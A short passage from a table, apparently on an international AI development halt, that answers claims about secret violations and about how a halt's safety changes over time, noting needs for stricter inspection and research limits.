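| A few secret violations would change little | No, if one system could cause a catastrophe | Requires much stricter inspection |
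| A halt would become safer as it lasted | No, unless it also limits research | Makes a broken agreement more dangerous |
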